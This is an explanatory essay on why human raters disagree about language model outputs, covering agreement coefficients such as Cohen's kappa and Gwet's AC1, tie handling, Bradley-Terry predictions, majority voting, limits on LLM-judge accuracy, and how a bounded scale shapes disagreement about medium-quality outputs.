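# Where human raters disagree about language model outputs: quality level, type of task and fatigue

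## How people rate language model outputs, and how their agreement is measured

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many prompts have no answer key, so developers and researchers ask people to judge the replies, or outputs. These people are called raters, annotators or judges, and they often disagree. Three beliefs about this are common: that raters agree on clear cases and disagree on medium-quality ones, that they agree more about factual answers than about creative writing, and that their judgment gets worse over long sessions. Testing these beliefs requires a measure of agreement, and the usual measures can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

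### Who rates, and what for

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The same group ran Chatbot Arena, a public website where any visitor could put a question to two anonymous models and vote, unpaid, for the better answer. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 20 experts who each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

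Some ratings are collected to compare models, and enough votes produce a ranking. Developers also use ratings to train a reward model, which learns to predict which output people prefer and is then used to train the language model. A third use is checking an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, by comparing its judgments with people's. Disagreement among raters harms each use differently. In a ranking, stray votes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns from individual items, so raters who contradict each other give it contradictory training data.

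### One prompt, two answers

One of Wu and Aji's questions was about the most effective ways to deal with stress. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a sensible answer recommending regular exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, meditation and support from friends, family or a professional. Under instructions to include errors, it wrote another recommending ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a made-up blend of flute-playing and yoga.

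In single-output scoring, a rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. The sensible answer might get a 5 and the coffee answer a 1. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees both answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The rater would pick the sensible answer here, but we couldn't tell from that choice alone whether either answer was good.

Many studies use both separate ratings and pairwise comparisons. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had three freelancers give yes/no ratings to 30 stories, partly to check LLM judges, and had three compare 20 pairs of stories. One reason to choose separate ratings is that they require fewer judgments. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, although separate scores may miss subtle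 differences. Wu and Aji had twelve versions of each answer to 40 questions, so showing every pair in both orders took 5,280 comparisons.

The rating format can also change how models rank. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, collected judgments of the same eight texts, two from each of four models, in four formats. Direct scoring took raters 26 minutes on average, and pairwise comparison took 61. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last in all four formats, but pairwise comparison put Luminous Base second, while the other formats put Llama-2-70B second. One swap on eight texts is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the formats are interchangeable.

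### Two meanings of "clear case"

A clear case can mean a pair of outputs with a wide quality gap, like the two answers above, or a single output that is plainly good or plainly bad. Outputs that are clear cases in the second sense can still be hard to compare. A rater would have little trouble scoring two sensible answers about stress separately, but may have no basis for saying which is better. Zheng and colleagues made pairs of this kind by running GPT-3.5 twice on the same question, and noted that even people could not always tell the results apart.

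The reverse also happens, where an answer is hard to score but easy to compare with another. One answer about stress in Wu and Aji's set has minor errors. It suggests yoga and tennis, but also running a marathon and sleeping ten hours. Raters could debate whether it deserves a 3 or a 4, but it is clearly better than an answer that suggests drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

The statement that raters agree on clear cases contains two claims: raters comparing two outputs agree more when the gap in quality is larger, and raters scoring single outputs disagree most in the middle of the scale. Either could be true without the other, so evidence from pairwise comparisons does not settle a question about single scores.

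### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more raters, the usual method is to average over pairs. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs matches, so their agreement is one third, but an outside judge who votes A agrees with two of the three. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. They give this example as a caution about that result, which does not show that GPT-4 is the better judge.

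Raw agreement has a more general weakness, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, describes: it overstates reliability when one label dominates. Two raters who each accept 94 outputs out of 100 at random, without reading any, will still agree on about 89. Chance-corrected coefficients try to subtract this luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

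Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label. Pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of one rater's share for that label times the other's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Two raters can agree equally often on two batches of outputs and have very different kappas. Suppose they accept or reject 100 outputs in each batch and agree on 92. In the first batch, both accept 90, both reject 2, and each accepts 4 that the other rejects. Each has then accepted 94, so Pₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887, and kappa is about 0.29. In the second batch, both accept 46, both reject 46, and again each accepts 4 that the other rejects. Each has accepted 50, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

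This "kappa paradox" arises because kappa is divided by 1 − Pₑ, the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.5 in the balanced batch but only 0.113 in the skewed one. With the label shares fixed, one more percentage point of raw agreement therefore raises kappa by 0.02 in the balanced batch and by almost 0.09 in the skewed one. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, illustrates both conditions. Where one rating dominated, small fluctuations could push kappa below zero. For counts that spread well across their range, linearly weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.91.

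Kappa is zero when one rater gives every output the same label and the other does not, however often they agree. If one rater accepts all 100 outputs and the other accepts 92, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 0.92, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which two annotators checked the work of an automated pipeline and found most of it correct, reports a kappa of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator never varied the label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models, and also for one on which they agreed about all 14. The second 0.00 must be a convention, because when raters agree completely, kappa is 1 if they used more than one label and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they used only one.

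This matters for the idea that raters agree about plainly good outputs, because nearly every label in a batch of such outputs will be "accept", and kappa may be low even though the raters hardly ever differ.

### Other coefficients for the same ratings

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count large differences in scores as worse than small ones. It calculates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all raters, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label rates. For two raters who label everything, alpha and kappa nearly coincide when both raters use the labels at the same rates, but can differ otherwise, so James is inexact in treating them as mathematically equivalent in this case.

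Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives this term as the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where p is a label's overall share. For accept/reject decisions, the term is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when the two labels are equally common and shrinks as one becomes more common, whereas kappa's chance term grows. A related coefficient, AC2, extends AC1 to ordered scores.

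Here are the batches described above, all with 92% raw agreement:

| Both accept | Both reject | Only rater 1 accepts | Only rater 2 accepts | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

AC1 can be high even when raters seldom agree on which outputs to reject, so it isn't simply right where kappa is wrong. In the middle row, ten outputs were rejected by at least one rater and only two by both. A developer who hired these raters to catch bad outputs has good reason to worry, yet AC1 is 0.91. Two raters who each accepted 94% of outputs at random, without reading them, would get an AC1 of about 0.87 and a kappa of zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on recommending legal documents, argues for AC2 because it stays stable when, say, 90% of ratings fall in one category,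 and *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* holds that AC1 "correctly reflects" the high agreement in its skewed attributes. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) is more careful, following Vach and Gerke in arguing that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and does not repair the old estimate.

Scores on a scale raise a further question, since a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ordinary kappa treats both as plain misses. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance:

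quadratic-weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each score 100 outputs from 1 to 5, and each uses every score 20 times. They match on 60 outputs and differ by one point on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.50. The average squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.90. The usability study of geospatial models shows the same effect. On the dimension with the most disagreements, all by one level, weighted kappa was 0.912 and ordinary kappa was lower.

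Coefficients from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Even within one study, the choice of coefficient can change how strong the agreement appears. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same clinicians' ratings of schizoid personality disorder. On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, which many papers use, the kappa is "moderate" and the AC1 is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* objects to applying that scale to AC1. Raters in a study with a kappa of 0.3 may have agreed as often as raters in a study with a kappa of 0.8, but on outputs that were more uniformly good. To check for this, a reader also needs the raw agreement and the share of ratings that fell under each label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently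 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa for this reason, though its raters are language models.

### What happens to ties

Pairwise comparison leaves the analyst one more choice. Wu and Aji found kappas of only 0.09 to 0.14 between people and LLM judges, and 0.08 between their crowd workers and their experts. Zheng and colleagues had reported agreement of more than 80% between GPT-4 and people. Wu and Aji attribute the discrepancy largely to discarded votes: Zheng and colleagues' figure is about 80% without ties and inconsistent votes, and about 60% with them. (An inconsistent vote is one where an LLM judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places.)

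Leaving out ties also raises the measured agreement between human raters. On the opening questions of MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues found that raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 67% and 82%. For the opening questions, the higher figure is based on a third fewer votes, 479 instead of 721.

Agreement rises partly because random voting produces 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two. Bennett's S, which corrects for chance by treating all options as equally likely, turns the 63% into about 0.44 and the 81% into 0.62. A substantial gap remains, presumably because raters declare ties on close pairs, where they would otherwise disagree.

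Wu and Aji describe the 60% figure as "slightly better than random guessing", which would be fair if raters had two options. With three options, the same correction for chance gives 0.40, far above the kappas of about 0.1 in their data. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but ties probably explain only part of the gap. Wu and Aji also used different raters and deliberately flawed answers.

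The instructions given to raters also affect measured agreement. Zheng and colleagues asked their raters to use the tie button sparingly and let them skip up to five questions they were not confident about. Skipping probably raises agreement by removing hard questions. Discouraging ties makes raters choose between some outputs that are nearly equal, and those choices stay in the data after the analyst drops the ties.

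## Choosing between two outputs: agreement rises with the quality gap

If one answer is far better than another, most raters should pick the same one. If the two are equally good, raters can only guess, and their choices should match about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, predicts how often raters will agree when the quality gap is between these extremes. Chatbot Arena uses it to rank language models, and most reward models rely on it too, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

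### What the Bradley-Terry model predicts

Suppose every output has a score for its quality. A rater perceives each score with some random error, perhaps from reading too fast or dwelling on one detail, and picks the output that seems better. If the errors follow a suitable bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the rater prefers the better output with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the quality gap, the difference between the two true scores. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version that divides d by the size of the error, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Preference data reveal only the result of that division. The gap in the formula is therefore a gap relative to the raters' error, and a confusing prompt can shrink it even when one answer is much better.

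Two independent raters agree when both pick the better output, with probability p², or both pick the worse one, with probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Quality gap d | One rater picks the better output | Two raters agree | Three raters all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 41% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 86% |

With a quality gap of 1, a rater picks the better output almost three times in four, but two raters still disagree on 39% of such pairs.

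These figures assume that raters choose independently, make errors of similar size and cannot declare a tie. Above all, they assume that raters share one ranking and would all pick the same output if they made no errors. Suppose instead that 60% of raters firmly prefer output A and 40% firmly prefer output B. Two raters will agree 52% of the time, the same rate as if everyone preferred A but errors reduced p to 0.6. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because raters with firm preferences would always repeat their choice, while error-prone raters would repeat it only 52% of the time.

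Preferences do differ between people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found opposing preferences in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. With three or more outputs per prompt, researchers can also test whether raters share a ranking by looking for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles should be rare if raters share a ranking and more common if groups of raters have different tastes. *TASTE* (2026) proposes this test for new preference data and applies it to designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, four per prompt. Most data on language models contain only two outputs per prompt, which is too few for the test.

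### Agreement and the gap in real ratings

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction with human raters while evaluating Meta's language models of the same name. The evaluation used about 4,000 prompts, and three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models the raters were comparing. It was towards the low end for models with similar win rates, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, where Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. It was towards the high end where one model was clearly stronger, as when the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 won more than 75% of comparisons against Falcon 40B.

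The rise is in the predicted direction, but some of it may come from the coefficient, because its correction for chance agreement shrinks when one model wins most of the comparisons. With two options and 70% raw agreement, AC1 is 0.40 if the models win equally often and 0.56 if one of them gets 80% of the votes. That difference is almost as large as the whole range in Meta's data. Meta's scale had seven points, so the calculation does not apply exactly, but the AC2 values alone are not enough to tell how much more often the raters agreed.

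Meta also collected over a million comparisons to train its reward models, and asked raters how strongly they preferred the output they chose. Touvron and colleagues then checked how often each reward model predicted the rater's choice on comparisons held back from training:

| Rater's stated preference | Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | Safety model, safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
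| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

We would expect the bottom row if raters were nearly guessing, since no model can predict random choices. But we would also expect it if people reliably saw subtle differences that the reward models didn't detect. Two of Meta's choices may also have strengthened the pattern. The training method rewarded the models for scoring strongly preferred outputs further above the alternatives, which helped most on distinct pairs. Meta also left out safety comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe output to a safe one. Still, Touvron and colleagues state that their human raters also agreed more on distinct pairs than on similar ones.

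MT-bench gives firmer evidence about wide gaps. Zheng and colleagues paired six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and compared the difference in win rate within each pair with how often GPT-4, as judge, agreed with human raters. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. These figures measure agreement between GPT-4 and people, but they also set a minimum for agreement among people, because GPT-4 could match almost every human vote only if the humans voted almost unanimously.

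For evenly matched models, agreement was 70%, although a quality gap of zero should give 50%. Agreement can be higher because a win rate describes a model's results across all prompts, while raters compare individual outputs. Two models can win equally often because all their answers are about equally good, in which case raters would guess, or because each is clearly better on half the prompts, in which case raters would agree. If GPT-4 matched individual raters on 70% of the votes, the raters must have agreed with one another on at least 58%, so some pairs of outputs from evenly matched models must have differed visibly in quality.

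GPT-4's verdicts were also more consistent when the quality gap was wide. Zheng and colleagues had it judge each pair of answers in both orders. Its verdict was the same both times for 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which performed similarly, and for 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

Human raters may also agree more when the quality gap is larger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the 15-point difference could easily be chance. The test also measures whether raters agree with themselves, which they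 could do even while disagreeing with one another.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger dataset, with three to five ratings for each of more than 40,000 pairs, but its published agreement figure is hard to interpret. Raters chose from six options, running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie.

The reported agreement for HelpSteer3 is a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for this kind of task. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three ratings per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. The first step alone can create agreement. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three will always choose the same answer, so keeping the best three would make their choices look unanimous.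 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering contributes to the high kappa. The filtering is a reasonable way to clean training data, but it makes the kappa a poor measure of how often raters agree before cleaning.

Raters also agree more than the quality gap predicts when the two models are related. Bakshi and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million Arena votes. For each pair of language models, they used results against shared opponents to predict how often one should beat the other, then compared the prediction with the pair's direct matchups. The predictions were accurate on average for unrelated models, but votes between related models were more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, when the prediction was 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the votes were as lopsided as if the gap had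 been 37% wider.

Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the theory of choice. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so a rater can compare them directly. Two very different answers may force the rater to weigh, say, brevity against thoroughness, which leaves more room for error and taste. If the same multiplier applied to individual pairs of answers, agreement at a gap of 1 would rise from 61% to 68%. But voters also declared more ties between versions of one model (44% of comparisons, against 35% for unrelated models), and the 37% effect falls to 21% in an analysis that keeps every tie. Similar answers seem to produce either a tie or a fairly clear verdict.

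### Are close pairs becoming more common?

If the leading models are converging in quality, raters may face more close pairs than in 2023, and older agreement figures may be too high for current work. I know of no published series that tracks the share of close pairs over time, and the obvious substitutes are poor measures of it.

One substitute is the share of ties on Chatbot Arena. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict a tie better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. Rating systems also predicted votes better, by a relative 1 to 3%, when they ignored ties while updating the models' ratings. More ties could therefore mean that visitors are asking harder questions. Arena also chooses which models to pair, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that Arena changes its sampling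 weights as models are added and removed. That alone could raise or lower the share of close pairs.

Agreement rates from different years are also hard to compare. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. On MT-bench, the rate was 81%, excluding ties. The newer rate may be lower because the experts were reading reports instead of chat answers, or because MT-bench included mismatches as wide as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B.

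Even if models converge, their outputs may still differ clearly in quality. In the memory study, both answers in a pair came from the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5), but only one drew on stored information about the user. Participants called one answer much better in 291 of 821 judgments and declared a tie in 148. These proportions are not typical, because the researchers selected the 15 pairs in every 100 that differed most. But a developer who chooses pairs carefully can get many clear preferences from a single current model. How a project builds its pairs may therefore affect agreement more than how close the leading models are.

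### How many raters a pair needs

Taking a majority vote reduces error, but much less on close pairs. The table shows how often the majority picks the better output if raters err independently and share one ranking:

| One rater | Two raters agree | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 58% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
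| 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better output in every pair, a majority vote of five raters picks it only 68% of the time. When each rater's chance is 90%, a majority vote of three picks it 97% of the time. Matching that with raters at 60% would take about 85 of them.

Extra ratings help most when the quality gap is moderate, even though raters disagree most on the closest pairs. If each rater picks the better output with probability p, going from one rater to a majority vote of three raises the chance of a correct choice by 5 percentage points at p = 0.6, almost 10 at p = 0.8 and 7 at p = 0.9, with the largest gain near p = 0.79. Mistakes on very close pairs also matter less, because the two outputs are nearly as good as each other. And if a split vote reflects different tastes, more raters will only give a more precise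 estimate of the share who prefer each output.

Asking two raters, and a third only if they disagree, always gives the same result as a majority of three but needs fewer ratings on average: 2.18 per pair at p = 0.9 and 2.48 at p = 0.6.

Whether to collect several ratings per pair also depends on what the ratings are for. If the goal is to rank models and new pairs are easy to produce, a fixed number of ratings usually gives a more reliable ranking when each one covers a new pair, because this averages out differences between prompts as well as raters' errors. Repeat ratings make more sense when the verdict on each pair matters, as in a test set for LLM judges or a small set of training data.

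To target the moderate pairs, a project has to recognise them early. One clue that is easy to collect is the first rater's stated strength of preference. An LLM judge's uncertainty is a weaker clue. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared it with the spread of human votes on 961 MT-bench items and found only weak correlations, and none for one small model making pairwise judgments. Reading behaviour may also help. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often, although rereading in general was associated with agreement.

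### The ceiling on LLM judges

Disagreement among people also limits how often an LLM judge can match them. Suppose that two raters agree 66% of the time and that all pairs are equally hard. Solving the agreement formula for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.66 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Even a judge that always picked the output most people prefer would match a single rater about 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, the rater disagrees with the majority, which no judge could predict from the outputs alone.

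Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose raters are unanimous on 32% of pairs and choose at random on the other 68%. Two raters still agree 66% of the time overall, but a perfect judge now matches a single rater only 66% of the time, on all of the easy pairs and half of the others. For any other mixture with the same agreement, the ceiling lies between 66% and 78%.

Collecting three votes per pair does not narrow this range, because three raters would be unanimous on 49% of pairs in both examples. Four raters would be unanimous on 38% of pairs in the first example and 40.5% in the second, a difference so small that detecting it would take thousands of pairs with four votes each.

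The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, but 71.4% is the lowest value that bound could have. The study's model reached 65.68%, and the study attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The study's model may therefore have much more room to improve than the study suggests.

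On the opening questions of MT-bench, raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, so the highest rate at which any judge could agree with individual raters is between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, which could be the maximum or a few points below it. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because its figure leaves out pairs on which it gave a tie or an inconsistent vote, and those were probably harder.

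Zheng and colleagues estimate the upper bound differently, by checking how often a single rater matched the human majority. Raters did so 90% of the time on the opening questions and 91% on the follow-ups. These figures are slightly above what the formula allows, probably because their definition does not exclude a rater's own vote from the majority. This can inflate agreement substantially when there are few votes per question. For example, three people flipping coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time.

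Some evaluations use a lower standard, which an LLM judge meets if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses this standard and classed GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, as "human-like". The human raters' average kappa was 0.801 over 1,994 items. A judge that passes this test is about as good as one typical rater but may still be worse than a majority of three, so passing does not justify replacing a panel with the judge.

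A low score can be equally misleading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts not written by language models. In the seven with higher human agreement, the average Krippendorff's alpha between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest language model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against people. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. In this second group, the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, though someone who saw only the models' scores might conclude that they had failed.

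*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Even a perfect judge would match human ratings less closely on such items. Correlations also tend to fall when ratings cover a narrower range, so the drop is not by itself evidence of a weakness in the judges.

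A better test of an LLM judge uses pairs on which several people agreed. In the first 66% example, where all pairs are equally hard, a perfect judge would match 98% of unanimous three-person verdicts. In the second example, it would match only 83%, because three people choosing at random will sometimes agree.

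## Scoring one output: whether raters disagree most about medium quality

When raters score one output at a time, their disagreement may depend not on a quality gap between two outputs but on the quality level, meaning where the output lies between very bad and very good. Many people expect raters to agree about very bad and very good outputs and disagree about medium ones. Part of that pattern would appear on any scale with a top and a bottom, and a natural way of checking for it will show it even in random scores.

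### How the scale limits disagreement

Suppose several raters score an output from 1 to 5, and their average score is m. The variance of their scores, which is the average squared distance from m, measures how much they disagree. If m is 1, every rater must have given a 1, so the variance is zero. The same holds at 5. In between, the variance cannot exceed

(m − 1)(5 − m)

Every score x is between 1 and 5, so (x − 1)(5 − x) is never negative. Its average over the raters equals (m − 1)(5 − m) minus the variance, where m is the mean score, so the variance can't exceed (m − 1)(5 − m). It reaches this limit only if every score is a 1 or a 5. The limit is 4 when m is 3, but only 1.75 when m is 1.5 or 4.5.

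A higher limit in the middle allows more disagreement there without requiring any, since every rater could give a 3. To say how much disagreement to expect, Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed the SOS hypothesis in 2011, in research on how people perceive the quality of media such as speech and video. (SOS stands for "standard deviation of opinion scores", and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) According to the hypothesis, the variance is a fixed fraction of its limit:

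variance = a(m − 1)(5 − m)

The fraction a is 0 if raters always agree and 1 if they are as divided as the scale allows. With a = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Average score | Largest possible variance | Expected variance | Standard deviation | Two raters give the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 46% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 32% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27% |
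| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 32% |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 46% |

The last column requires a rule for individual scores as well as a variance, so it uses BinoVotes, a model from *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026). In this model, a rater starts at 1 and has four chances to add a point, each with the same probability, so *a* is exactly 0.25.

*A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) fits the SOS formula to 16 tests of speech, image and video quality. The values of *a* ranged from 0.145 to 0.255, so the disagreement in the table is about as large as in the test where raters disagreed most.

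They also found a flaw in the formula. If nine raters give a 1 and one gives a 2, the average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.09, and no set of whole-number scores with that average can have a smaller variance. With a = 0.15, the formula predicts 0.06, which is below that minimum. The same problem occurs somewhere on the scale whenever a is below 0.25, as it is in most real tests.

Pieper and Voran's replacement formula allows the curve to be flatter in the middle. In the test where raters disagreed least, the fitted variance is 0.52 at an average score of 3, 0.48 at 2 and 4, and 0.35 at 1.5 and 4.5. In the test where they disagreed most, it is 1.00, 0.79 and 0.49 at the same scores. Both curves peak at 3, but the first is flatter between 2 and 4 and falls substantially only near the ends.

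These curves can't show whether raters agree more about bad files than about good ones, because the replacement formula is symmetric by design. Pieper and Voran defend this choice by saying that when they have seen asymmetry in such data, they could trace it to missing or limited data.

### Equally unsure raters can agree more at the ends

Ratings can vary less at the ends of the scale even if raters judge very good and very bad outputs no more reliably than medium ones. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues, 2022) simulates raters whose impressions of quality follow a bell curve. Each simulated rater rounds the impression to the nearest whole number, recording anything below the scale as a 1 and anything above it as a 5.

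If the impressions follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.01, and two raters give the same score 27% of the time. If the same curve is centred on 1, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.63 and agreement rises to 54%. The raters are equally unsure in both cases, but they agree more at the bottom because many different impressions become a 1.

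The same thing would happen to very good outputs. Two raters may both give an answer a 5 although one thinks it adequate and the other outstanding. A team comparing its best outputs would learn little from such agreement, and would do better with a longer scale or pairwise comparisons.

Average disagreement also depends on which outputs a project rates. A batch of excellent answers will show less variance than a batch of medium ones, even if the raters are no more careful. *KonVid-150k* (2019), a study of video quality, uses *a* to compare datasets because the average standard deviation partly reflects where the videos fall on the scale. For the same reason, falling variance in scores for newer language models could mean only that more of their outputs are near the top.

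The normal range of a is somewhat uncertain. Nawała and colleagues report that the 2011 paper found values from 0.11 to 0.33, but Pieper and Voran report that it found values from 0.038 to 0.249. In either case, raters' scores typically had no more than about a third of the variance that the scale allows.

### Outputs with both merits and faults

Raters may also disagree about medium-quality outputs because they value different things. Suppose two raters agree that an answer deserves a 5 for accuracy and a 1 for style. If one bases three quarters of the overall score on accuracy and the rest on style, that rater will give the answer a 4. If the other uses the opposite weights, that rater will give it a 2.

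Two raters who weight accuracy and style differently would still give the same score to an answer that deserved a 1 for both, a 3 for both or a 5 for both. By this reasoning, raters disagree about uneven outputs, not medium ones as such. Uneven outputs tend to get medium scores because an output can average near 1 or 5 only if nearly everything about it is bad or good.

Some medium outputs should therefore cause little disagreement while others cause a lot, and the variance can help tell them apart. If scores cluster around a single value and average 3, Pieper and Voran's analysis implies that their variance can't exceed 2, the variance when raters use all five scores equally often. A higher variance means that the scores form at least two separate clusters, such as 1s and 2s in one and 4s and 5s in the other. In their 16 tests, the fitted variances at an average of 3 were all about 1 or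 less, so raters probably rarely split into opposing groups. But those tests used recordings and videos, which may have fewer separate merits and faults than a long written answer, so such splits could be more common among people rating language models.

Hossfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016) use two simpler measures that also help here: the percentage of ratings that are "good or better" and the percentage that are "poor or worse". If every rater gives an output a 3, both percentages are zero. If half the raters give it a 1 and half give it a 5, both percentages are 50%, although the average is still 3.

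### Why sorting by the average is misleading

Sorting outputs by their average score is a biased way to test whether raters disagree most about medium quality. If one rater gives an output a 1 and another gives it a 5, the average is 3, so the most extreme disagreements fall in the middle group. Outputs that average 1 or 5 always show perfect agreement, because two scores can average 1, for example, only if both are 1s.

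The method finds a peak even if nobody reads the outputs. Suppose three people give every output a random score, with all five scores equally likely. The table compares two ways of sorting the outputs before checking how often the first two people agree:

| Score used for sorting | Agreement, sorted by the average of those two people's scores | Agreement, sorted by the third person's score |
|---|---|---|
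| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

With an average such as 2.5, the two people always disagree. Sorting by the average therefore makes even random scores seem to agree very well at the ends of the scale and poorly in the middle. Sorting by the third person's score correctly shows no pattern, because that score isn't used to measure agreement.

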